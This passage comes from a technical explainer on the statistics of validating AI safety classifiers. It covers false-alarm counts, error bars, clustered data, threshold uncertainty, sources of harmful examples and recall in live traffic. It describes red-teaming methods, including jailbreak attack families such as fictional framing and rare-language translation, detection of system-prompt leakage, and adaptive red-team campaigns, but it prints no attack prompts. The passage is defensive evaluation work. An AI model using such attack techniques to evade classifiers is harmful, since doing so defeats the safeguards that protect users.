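The measured rejection must be higher than the claimed rejection. Ten false alarms in 170,000 harmless cases give a measured rejection of 17,000, but support a claim of only 10,000. With 100 false alarms, a measured rejection of 11,800 is enough for the same claim.

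The lower rows are more practical than they look because people only have to read the flagged exchanges. To show a rate of one in 100,000 with 30 false alarms, a team runs the classifier on 4.1 million exchanges and reads the few dozen it flags, since some of those may actually be harmful.

### The rule of 30

An upper bound can show whether the rate is low enough. For measuring the rate, there is a rule from biometrics (the recognition of people by fingerprint, face or voice). Mansfield and Wayman (2002) state in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* that a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. Iyer traces the rule to *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, a 2000 paper on voice recognition by George Doddington and colleagues.

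The rule follows from the $1/\sqrt{k}$ error. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and $1.645/\sqrt{30} = 0.30$, so 30 errors give a 30% margin at 90% confidence. The same calculation gives 11 errors for a 50% margin and about 270 for a 10% margin. Iyer lists 50 errors for a 30% margin at 95% confidence.

The intervals are only approximately symmetric. After 30 false alarms, the exact 90% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 28% below the measured rate to 36% above it. The corresponding interval for rejection runs from about 26% below the measured value to 39% above it.

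A team needs 30 false alarms on each kind of harmless traffic it wants to report on. *NIST SRE 1996 2001*, an account of NIST's voice recognition tests, cites the rule as a guide to how large a test's subsets must be. A safety team with 30 false alarms overall might have only four on chemistry homework, which is too few to estimate the false alarm rate for chemistry students precisely.

Iyer also warns against treating the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the size of the test is then unknown in advance. Stopping at a set number of errors also biases the estimate slightly, since the last case is always an error. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the example of a physicist who looks at 100 events and stops when the tenth passes a filter. The plain estimate of 10% is too high, and the unbiased estimate is $(k-1)/(N-1)$, or 9.1%. After 30 false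 alarms, the correction is only about 3%, compared with a sampling error of 18%. Stopping whenever the rejection happens to look good introduces a worse bias, which no such formula corrects.

### The counts behind published rejections

A reader who knows the size of the test set can often work out how many false alarms a published rejection came from. Qu and colleagues released their jet dataset, JetClass, in 2022 with 2 million test jets in the background class. For top quarks that decay entirely into quarks, they reported these rejections at 50% efficiency, without error bars:

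| Tagger | Rejection | Background jets that passed | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFN | 797 | about 2,510 | 2% |
| P-CNN | 2,907 | 688 | 4% |
| ParticleNet | 10,526 | 190 | 7% |
| Particle Transformer, plain version | 17,699 | 113 | 9% |
| Particle Transformer | 32,787 | 61 | 13% |

The last figure is 2,000,000 divided by 61, rounded to a whole number. It would have been 32,258 with one more jet and 33,333 with one fewer, so the final digits are not meaningful. The exact 95% interval runs from about 25,500 to 42,900.

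Even so, the counts support the paper's main comparison. The Particle Transformer's rejection is about three times ParticleNet's, a difference too large to be due to sampling error. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 4.2 for that ratio.

A published error bar may leave out the sampling error from the test set. On an older benchmark with 200,000 background test jets, Qu and colleagues report a rejection of $2{,}766 \pm 130$ at 30% efficiency for the fine-tuned Particle Transformer. The 130 is the spread over nine training runs, all scored on the same test jets. About 72 background jets passed, so the sampling error is about 12%, or 330, more than twice the printed error. The best earlier tagger had a rejection of 2,195, which means about 91 jets passed. The difference of 19 jets is 1.5 times the standard error for independent counts, so the reported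 26% improvement is less certain than the error bars suggest.

*Pulling the Higgs and Top needles from the jet stack* (Aguilar-Saavedra, 2021) describes taggers for jets that contain an electron or a muon. It warns in a footnote that with a few tens of thousands of test events, statistical fluctuations may matter for rejections above 5,000. One of the reported rejections is 11,000. At that rejection, only three to five of 30,000 to 50,000 test jets would pass the tagger, and the error would be roughly 45% to 60%.

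Aguilar-Saavedra then divides the 11,000 by 0.020, the share of ordinary jets that contain a suitable muon, and gets an overall rejection of 550,000. The calculation is legitimate, and it can help with safety classifiers that work in stages. If a first classifier escalates 10% of harmless traffic, 100,000 escalated harmless exchanges represent a million original ones, and the slower second classifier only has to score the 100,000. This saves computation and supports a larger rejection claim, but it doesn't improve the relative error, which still depends on how many false alarms pass both stages.

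### Error bars when the count is zero

The usual formula for the standard error of a rate, $\sqrt{f(1-f)/N}$, gives zero when there are no false alarms, and physicists disagree about whether that is a mistake.

Ullrich and Xu (2008), in *Treatment of Errors in Efficiency Calculations*, call the result absurd. If a single event fails a selection, the formula implies complete certainty that the efficiency is zero. They propose a Bayesian calculation that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After $k$ events in $N$, the expected rate is

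$$\frac{k+1}{N+2},$$

and when $k=0$, the standard deviation is about $1/N$ instead of zero.

Fewell (2024), in *Uncertainties in ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) Curves Derived from Counting Data*, defends assigning zero uncertainty to an efficiency of exactly zero. Fewell defines uncertainty as how much the result would change if the whole analysis were repeated, and argues that an efficiency of exactly zero requires a threshold beyond every possible score, so every repetition would give zero again. Fewell also rejects the assumption that $N$ is fixed, arguing that the numbers of passing and failing events fluctuate independently, but this leads to the same formula. Fewell adds that the ends of a ROC curve don't matter for comparing classifiers, since all ROC curves have the same end points.

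Fewell's argument holds only for a threshold at infinity, and a validator's threshold is finite. If 30,000 harmless cases produce no false alarms at that threshold, the next 30,000 may well produce two. All ROC curves meet at the corner, but they can differ greatly just beside it, where a rare-harm classifier has to operate. Fewell's example doesn't reach that region, because its lowest point has 75 background events. He also accepts that his formula needs large counts and cites about 10 as the usual minimum.

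When a validator has seen no false alarms, Ullrich and Xu's approach can be used to estimate how high the true rate could still be. The distribution of possible rates is lopsided, so their standard deviation summarizes it poorly, but the same calculation gives a 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/(N+1)}$, which is nearly the same as the limit from the rule of three.

The agreement depends on the starting assumption, or prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) notes that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives an upper limit of about $1.9/N$. After 30,000 clean cases, it would support a rejection of 15,600 instead of 10,000. The paper recommends using a prior that reflects what people know and reporting the full distribution. That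 makes sense for an internal decision, but when a developer reports a rejection to outsiders, the Clopper-Pearson bound is preferable because it requires no prior. Either way, the report should state the method, since even a single software framework can offer many. *Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) notes that ROOT offers Clopper-Pearson intervals, several approximations and Bayesian intervals with different priors.

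### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent cases, and test sets often violate that assumption. One user may paste the same unusual document into twenty exchanges. A language model asked to write 10,000 harmless questions may produce variations on a few hundred templates. If the classifier misclassifies one case in such a cluster, it will probably misclassify others.

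For clusters of $m$ cases, with correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of any two cases in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the measured rate. With $\rho=0$, every case counts in full, and with $\rho=1$, each cluster counts as one case. Suppose a test has 100,000 exchanges, 20 from each of 5,000 users. A correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective sample size to about 34,000, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to about 9,500.

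For rare false alarms, $\rho$ has a simple meaning. It is very nearly the chance that the classifier flags a second case from a cluster, given that it has flagged the first. A tester can therefore estimate the effect from how the false alarms group together. If cluster $c$ contains $k_c$ false alarms, the effective number of false alarms is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_c k_c\right)^2}{\sum_c k_c^2}.$$

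If 40 false alarms came from 40 users, the effective number of independent false alarms is 40 and the error on the rejection is 16%. If they came from five users with eight each, the effective number is 5 and the error is 45%, which is more than 1,000 for a rejection of 2,500.

Repeated cases still add information. Mansfield and Wayman compare two biometric tests that take the same effort, one with 200 volunteers who make six attempts each and the other with 240 volunteers who make one attempt each. By the formula above, the 1,200 repeated attempts give more information than the 240 single ones unless the correlation is above 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman recommend recruiting as many people as practical first, then collecting enough attempts from each to satisfy the rule of three or the rule of 30. They describe both rules as over-optimistic for dependent trials. For a safety classifier, the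 equivalent is to sample many users, topics and weeks before taking more exchanges from each.

When clusters overlap or differ in size, a bootstrap is more practical than a formula. The tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn user's exchanges together, recalculates the false positive rate and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these rates estimates the error in the original rate. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Data Dependence on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, resample whole sets of scores in a similar way, because repeated use of the same speakers affects the standard error.

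The bootstrap fails when the test has no false alarms, because every resample also has none. The data then contain no information about the correlation. A cautious tester can count users instead of exchanges. If none of the 5,000 users had a false alarm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 5,000 on the share of users who would have one. The rate per exchange can't be higher than that, so the supported rejection is about 1,700. Treating all 100,000 exchanges as independent would give 33,000.

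### Two classifiers on the same cases

Testing two classifiers on the same harmless cases makes them easier to compare, because their errors are correlated. Some cases are difficult for both, and the false alarms they share don't show which classifier is better. A paired comparison therefore uses only the cases that one classifier flags and the other doesn't. If the two have equal false positive rates, each of these cases is equally likely to have been flagged by either classifier.

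Suppose classifier A raises 40 false alarms on 100,000 harmless cases and classifier B raises 28. If the counts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{40+28}=8.2$, so a gap of 12 could easily be chance. But suppose both classifiers flag 25 of the same cases. Then A alone flags 15 and B alone flags 3. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 18 coin tosses is 0.8%, which is good evidence that B is better. If they shared only five false alarms, the split would be 35 to 23, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 15%.

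False-alarm counts alone aren't enough to compare two classifiers tested on the same examples. On one task in JetClass, recognizing Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks, 188 background jets passed the Particle Transformer and 209 passed its plain version. If the counts were independent, the difference would be about one standard error. If 150 of the jets passed both classifiers, it would be about two. Qu and colleagues report only the rejections, so a reader can't tell which estimate is closer. Publishing the number of shared false alarms would let readers calculate the standard error correctly.

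Both classifiers still need thresholds that give the same detection efficiency. When cases come in clusters, the tester should also resample whole clusters and recalculate the difference each time, because eight disagreements caused by one user's document are not eight independent observations.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

A team without enough harmless cases may be tempted to fit a smooth curve to the highest harmless scores and extend it beyond the data. Extreme-value theory provides the usual curve. For a wide class of distributions, the scores above a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which gives

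$$f(t) \approx \frac{k_u}{N}\left(1+\xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $f(t)$ is the false positive rate at threshold $t$, and $k_u$ is the number of harmless cases above $u$. The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ come from the fit. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

The method assumes that the scores vary continuously, that the cases are independent and that the tail keeps the same form beyond the last observed score. Probabilities that pile up at 1 violate the first assumption. Converting them to log-odds spreads them out but can't separate scores that the software has already rounded to the same value.

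When the assumptions hold, the gain can be large. Suppose a tester has 100,000 harmless cases, of which 1,000 score above $u$, and the true false positive rate at the chosen threshold is one in 100,000. A direct count would find one false alarm on average, with an error of about 100%. If the tester knows that the tail is exponential, they can use the 1,000 high scores to estimate the rate to within about 22%. A direct count would need about 2 million cases to be as precise.

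Most of that gain comes from knowing the shape parameter $\xi$ in advance. If the tester has to estimate $\xi$ too, the standard error grows to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, which is about as informative as a direct count of three false alarms. The fit is then equivalent to having about three times as much data, instead of twenty times.

The extrapolation can be badly wrong if the harmless cases include a second population. Suppose one harmless exchange in 20,000 belongs to an unusual group, such as exam questions about treating nerve-agent poisoning, and the classifier scores this group as high as real attacks. The sample would contain about five of these exchanges, too few to change an exponential curve fitted to 1,000 scores by much. The curve would still predict a rejection near 100,000, when the true rejection would be about 17,000. In this case a direct count would reveal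 the problem, because it would find about six false alarms where the curve predicts one.

Both methods could miss a rarer group. If it made up one exchange in 300,000, the sample would have a 72% chance of containing none of its exchanges. A team that extended its curve to a false positive rate of one in a million would then claim a rejection of 1,000,000 when the true value was about 230,000, and its data would not reveal the error. With no false alarms in the sample, the rule of three would support a claim of only 33,000, which would be correct.

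Language models plausibly produce such groups. The overconfident errors that Chegini and colleagues describe could form one, and the smooth decline of ordinary scores does not predict how often such errors occur. A fitted tail is still useful for planning, such as estimating how many exchanges a team must run to see 30 false alarms. The team can also check it easily by fitting the curve to 100,000 cases, predicting the number of false alarms in a million new ones, and counting how many occur.

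## How many harmful examples a detection claim needs

A team can run its classifier on millions of harmless exchanges, but it may have only a few dozen harmful examples. This shortage limits what the team can claim about detection. If the team uses the harmful examples' scores to set the threshold, the shortage also makes the measured rejection of harmless exchanges less precise.

Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the classifier catches all $n$ harmful test cases. If the cases are independent and the true detection efficiency is $\varepsilon$, the chance of this result is $\varepsilon^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% lower bound:

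$$\varepsilon_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the exact form of the rule of three, applied to misses instead of false alarms. Twenty detections in 20 support only "at least 86%". A claim of 95% needs 59 in 59, and a claim of 99% needs 299 in 299. If the classifier misses some cases, the same claim takes more examples:

| Efficiency to be shown | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
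| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

The zero-miss test needs the fewest examples, but good classifiers often fail it. A classifier that truly catches 99% of harm has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 examples. With 124 examples and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 87%, and passing still supports the 95% claim. The team has to choose the number of examples and permitted misses in advance. If it adds examples after each miss until the bound looks good enough, the result no longer supports that claim.

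### Setting the threshold with a zero-miss test

A tester can also move the threshold until the classifier passes. Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* for shop checkouts that estimate a customer's age from a photo, where underage customers are the positives. The tester sets the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test set, then reports the true negative rate, which is the share of adults who get through without a manual check.

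The result depends heavily on the number of positives. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two algorithms on a public collection of face photos, training each one three times. Each of their four sets of minors contained all the photos in the smaller sets. The table gives the range of true negative rates for adults aged 18 to 49.

| Photos of minors | CORAL-CNN | OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40–47% | 51–59% |
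| 200 | 34–41% | 28–53% |
| 600 | 34–35% | 28–33% |
| 1,550 | 25–35% | 5–21% |

Every run of OR-CNN beats every run of CORAL-CNN with 60 photos, but the order reverses with 600 or more. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest this may be because OR-CNN makes more of the very large errors that only a big sample is likely to contain. A safety team with 60 harmful examples could pick the wrong classifier in the same way.

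Adding a photo to a nested set can never make the test easier for any algorithm, so a regulator could define a series of increasingly strict tests. But a single example can determine the threshold. In another set of photos, human volunteers gave one subject an average age of 43, although the records listed him as six. The recorded age was clearly wrong, but it would have raised the threshold from 29 to 43. Before accepting a zero-miss threshold, a tester should reread the lowest-scoring harmful examples.

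Ivrissimtzis and colleagues caution that choosing the threshold after the test could make a system look more reliable than a test at a preset threshold would. The 95% bound still holds if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, because the chance that a threshold at the lowest of 59 harmful scores has a true efficiency below 95% is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. But any classifier with an adjustable threshold can pass, since a poor one can flag nearly everything, so the detection result means little without knowing how well the classifier rejects harmless cases.

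### The error a threshold inherits

Most teams don't put the threshold at the lowest harmful score, because they are willing to miss some harm in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose a team flags everything at or above the $j$-th lowest of $n$ harmful scores. To find the true efficiency of that threshold, give each harmful example a rank: the share of all possible harmful cases that score at least as high as it does. For a random example, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true efficiency is therefore the $(n-j+1)$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

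$$\varepsilon_{\text{true}} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n-j+1,\; j), \qquad \text{mean } \mu=\frac{n-j+1}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n+2}.$$

In the earlier example of 50 harmful scores and a target of 80%, the threshold goes at the 11th-lowest score. The true efficiency then follows a Beta(40, 11) distribution, with a 90% probability of being between 68% and 87%. A team that reports "80% efficiency" might therefore be missing nearly a third of the harm.

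The same distribution appears in conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out scores to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses it to show why larger samples help even though the usual guarantee holds for any sample size. That guarantee is an average over all the samples a team might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result from a single small sample can be far below that average, and proposes a guarantee for the sample the team actually has. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) interprets the lower tail of the distribution as the chance of drawing a bad sample.

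To guarantee with 95% confidence that a classifier catches at least 80% of harmful cases, a team with 50 harmful examples has to set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, which catches 45 of the 50. Tong and colleagues use the same rule to limit false alarms rather than misses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. With that many examples and a target of 80%, the standard deviation of the true detection rate would fall to 1.3 percentage points, but few teams will have 1,000 independent examples of a narrow harm.

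Choosing the threshold and measuring efficiency on the same few positives adds a bias. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 1,000 random samples, chose the cutoff with the best Youden index in each, and compared its sensitivity in that sample with the sensitivity of the best cutoff in the whole population. Samples of 100 people, with about ten cases of depression, overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, and samples of 1,000 overstated it by 1.8. Choosing the threshold to reach a fixed efficiency gives a smaller average bias.

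### The combined error on rejection

When the scores of harmful examples determine the threshold, an error in the efficiency causes an error in the rejection. If the threshold is too high, the classifier catches less harm than intended and raises fewer false alarms, so its rejection looks better than it would at the intended efficiency.

Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the true rejection at efficiency $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat R$ be the measured value. For small errors,

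$$\ln \hat R \approx \ln R(\varepsilon) + \delta + \frac{d\ln R}{d\varepsilon}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{true}}-\varepsilon).$$

The term $\delta$ is the error from counting $k$ false alarms, with variance $1/k$. The last term is the error in the efficiency multiplied by the slope of the log-rejection curve. The two errors are independent because they come from different examples, so their variances add. With $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$ as an approximation to the beta variance, this gives

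$$\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{R}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{k} + \left(\frac{d\ln R}{d\varepsilon}\right)^2\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

*ssROC* (2023), a paper on algorithms that identify medical conditions from patient records, splits the error in a ROC curve the same way. One part is the direct counting error, and the other is the error in the threshold multiplied by the slope.

Suppose the target efficiency is 80%, the team has 100 harmful examples, and 61 harmless cases score above the threshold. Let the slope have a size of 10, which means that each extra percentage point of efficiency costs about 10% of the rejection. Then

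$$\frac{\sigma_R}{R} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{61} + 10^2\times\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = \sqrt{0.016+0.160} = 0.42.$$

The 61 false alarms alone would give an error of 13%. The harmful examples raise it to 42% and account for 91% of the variance, so collecting more harmless data hardly helps:

| False alarms | Harmful examples | Error on rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 100 | 42% |
| 6,100 | 100 | 40% |
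| 61 | 400 | 24% |
| 61 | 1,000 | 18% |

A slope of 10 is realistic. The safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues ran without reasoning had an average slope of about 11 between false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, and about 7 between 1% and 3%. A team can estimate the slope for its own classifier from two nearby points on the ROC curve, but the estimate will be rough if only a few harmful examples score between the two thresholds.

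The formula becomes unreliable at an efficiency near 100%, because the threshold depends on one or two examples and the curve can bend sharply there. A bootstrap is safer for intermediate cases. The tester resamples both the harmful and the harmless examples, resets the threshold each time and recalculates the rejection. The bootstrap also fails when the threshold is at the lowest harmful score, because no resample can contain a score lower than those already collected.

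The second term applies to a claim such as "rejection at 80% efficiency". If the team has already frozen the threshold, it can instead report the rejection and the efficiency at that threshold as two separate measurements. In the example, the rejection would have an error of 13%, and the efficiency, measured on 100 new harmful cases, would have an error of four percentage points. This is clearer for judging one deployed classifier, but comparing two classifiers still requires setting them to the same efficiency, which brings back the second term. Using the same harmful examples for both cancels part of that term.

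The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of test cases. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, derived the best ratio for medical tests, and Dong, Tang and Rosenberger (2012), in *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials*, extended it to comparisons of two tests. For one classifier with false positive rate $f$, the ratio of $n$ harmful to $N$ harmless cases should be

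$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROC}'(f)}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{f(1-f)}},$$

where $\mathrm{ROC}'(f)$ is the slope of the ROC curve. They derived this for efficiency at a fixed false positive rate, but for small $f$ the two-term formula gives the same ratio. At a rejection of 10,000, with the efficiency and slope from the example, the best mix is one harmful case for every 25 harmless ones.

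The ratio of one harmful example to 25 harmless ones assumes that every example costs the same. If a harmful example costs 2,500 times as much as a harmless one, the ratio falls by a factor of 50, the square root of 2,500, to one harmful example per 1,250 harmless ones. A team with 100 harmful examples would then want about 125,000 harmless ones. Beyond that, its money is better spent on more harmful examples.

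### Where harmful examples come from

The statistics so far assume that the test cases are a random sample of the harm the classifier will encounter. Almost no team has such a sample. Teams usually combine examples from several sources, and the examples from each source can be easier or harder to detect than real harm.

Experts can write requests that are technically correct and dangerous, but they often state the danger openly and use the field's vocabulary, which makes the requests easy to flag. Someone trying to avoid detection has reason to be vague, split the request across several conversations or present it as homework. Experts can also make requests too obscure, by describing methods that real attackers would be unlikely to think of.

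Synthetic examples written by a language model are easy to produce, but the model may refuse to write the worst material, leaving a test set full of generic questions. It also tends to reuse a few templates, which reduces the effective sample size. If the same model wrote the classifier's training data, a high score may partly reflect that the classifier learned the model's style.

Red teamers search for wording that gets past the system, often with more time and feedback than an ordinary user has, so their best attacks are probably harder to detect than most real ones, though their first attempts can be easier. If a team saves only the prompts that defeated its current classifier, that classifier catches none of them, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement. Saving the failed attempts too avoids this problem.

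Real incidents are the most realistic examples, but a team has only the ones that somebody noticed. If the classifier found them, measuring its efficiency on them is circular. Finding the incidents nobody noticed requires sampling live traffic.

Public benchmarks combine several of these problems. Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

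Developers may also have trained on the benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B's score fell from 64.8% on the benchmarks to 24.1% on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that benchmark data in the training set may explain the larger drop, although the new prompts could also have been harder.

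A team should report the detection rate separately for each source of examples. If a classifier catches 99 of 100 synthetic examples and 10 of 20 red-team attacks, the pooled rate is 91%, which describes neither group and would rise if the team generated more synthetic examples. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest something similar for photos in which make-up or sunglasses disguise a subject's age. They recommend putting these photos in a separate attack set, testing on the ordinary photos first, and then testing on both together.

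### Holding out authors and attack families

An attack family is a group of prompts that use the same technique, such as hiding a request in a fictional story or translating it into a rare language. If a team splits its harmful examples at random into training and test sets, most families will appear in both. The measured detection rate then applies to new examples of known techniques, and may be much higher than the rate for unfamiliar techniques.

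To estimate performance on unfamiliar attacks, the team has to hold out whole attack families. It trains the classifier and sets the threshold without one family, tests on that family, and repeats this for each of the others. All of one red teamer's prompts also belong on the same side of the split, because a red teamer has favorite topics and turns of phrase that a classifier can learn to recognize.

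*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this method to test AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Each of four attack families served in turn as the test set, with roughly 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the attacks in one family and all of them in the other three.

This is strong evidence that AdvGuard recognizes those four families without having trained on them, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a fifth. If each family counts as one trial, four successes in four trials give a 95% lower bound of only 47% on the share of families the detector would recognize. Even that bound assumes the four are a random sample of future families, but attackers can design new ones to defeat the detector.

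More examples from the same families don't remove this uncertainty. If efficiency varies between families with a standard deviation of $\sigma_F$, and the test contains $K$ equally large families, the standard error of the average efficiency is at least about

$$\frac{\sigma_F}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

If the measured detection rates for ten attack families have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 4.7 points, whether each family has 20 examples or 20,000. The team should therefore add examples from a new family or a new author before adding more variations of an old attack. It should also publish the result for each family, because an average detection rate of 90% may include one technique that almost always evades the classifier.

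### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Safety reports often state that a set of harmful prompts produced no harmful outputs. To measure how strong this evidence can be, Kaur defines an evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result, within a fixed testing budget, can change the odds that the harm rate is elevated rather than acceptable. The harm rate is the share of test prompts that produce harmful output. For a system protected by a classifier, it is the share of attacks that get through, not the prevalence of harm in traffic.

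If the true harm rate is one in 1,000, a system has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 prompts, the chance is 73.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, a clean result on AdvBench supports a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one in 174.

Kaur also compares finding no harmful outputs with finding one. For 520 prompts, the table shows how strongly each result favors one of two harm rates, the second of which is half the first.

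| Harm rates compared | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 for the lower | 2 to 1 for the higher |

In the first row, even a result with one harmful output is evidence for the lower rate, because a system with a harm rate of 1% would have produced about five. Kaur uses this to argue, against critics who dismiss benchmarks entirely, that a test of ordinary size is informative about common failures. In the last row, a clean result barely helps distinguish the two systems, because both would nearly always produce one.

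The harm rate below which no affordable benchmark helps is approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

Here $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent prompts the team can run, $r$ is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and $\tau$ is the factor by which a clean result must reduce the odds of the higher rate. If the team can run 100,000 prompts, the lower rate is half the higher one, and a clean result only has to halve the odds, $p_{\min}$ is about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one in 72,000. If a clean result must reduce the odds tenfold, $p_{\min}$ rises to about one in 22,000. Kaur argues that below these rates, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

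The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost. An automated test could run ten million, but that would lower the boundary a hundredfold only if the prompts were independent. Nobody knows how to write ten million independent attacks, so independence is probably a tighter limit than computing time.

Correlation between outcomes matters even for small benchmarks. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a group, its effective sample size would be about 150. By Kaur's rough correction, the chance of a clean result at a harm rate of one in 1,000 would rise from 59% to about 86%. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound on the raw counts and a second bound from a model that includes the correlation, such as a beta-binomial.

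The choice of what to count can also hide dependence between examples. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

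Adaptive red teaming, in which a tester uses each answer to improve the next prompt, could provide much stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Fixed prompts would need to produce about 4,400 responses, none of them harmful, to lower the odds as much if unsafe systems had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

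The whole campaign counts as one trial, because a hundred prompts that build on each other are not independent. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first tester learned. The team also has to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable, such as one with the classifier switched off or weakened. Otherwise, a failed campaign could mean that the testers weren't good enough.

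## Estimating missed harm in real traffic

Test examples may not resemble what real users send, so the only way to estimate how much harm a classifier misses in deployment is to examine real traffic. Reviewers can read everything the classifier flags and count the true detections, but the misses are among the unflagged exchanges, which are far too numerous to read. This makes detection efficiency in deployment, usually called recall in this setting, the hardest number in a validation to measure.

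### What a random sample shows

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges. The classifier flags 5,000 of them, and reviewers find that 500 of the flagged exchanges are harmful. If $M$ is the number of harmful exchanges among the 9,995,000 unflagged ones, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{500}{500+M}.$$

At three minutes each, reading all the unflagged exchanges would take about 500,000 hours. The team instead reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds no harm. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or about 10,000 misses in total, so the team has shown only that recall is above about 5%.

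A larger random sample helps slowly. If reviewers have confirmed $G$ harmful cases, a recall of at least $t$ allows at most $G(1-t)/t$ misses, as *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database queries that a language model evaluates, points out. With 500 confirmed cases, the requirements are:

| Recall to be shown | Misses allowed | Random unflagged exchanges to read, with no harm found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 60,000 |
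| 80% | 125 | 235,000 |
| 90% | 55 | 520,000 |
| 95% | 26 | 1.05 million |

A good classifier would usually fail these tests. One that missed only 40 harmful exchanges would have 93% recall, but a sample of 520,000 exchanges would have a 12% chance of containing none of those 40.

Estimating recall is just as expensive as setting a bound on it. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that with $N$ random exchanges from all traffic, the standard error of a recall $\varepsilon$ is about

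$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{N\pi}},$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to $1/\pi$. If the true recall in the example were 80%, the traffic would contain 625 harmful exchanges, and a standard error of five percentage points would take about a million labels.

### The elusion test

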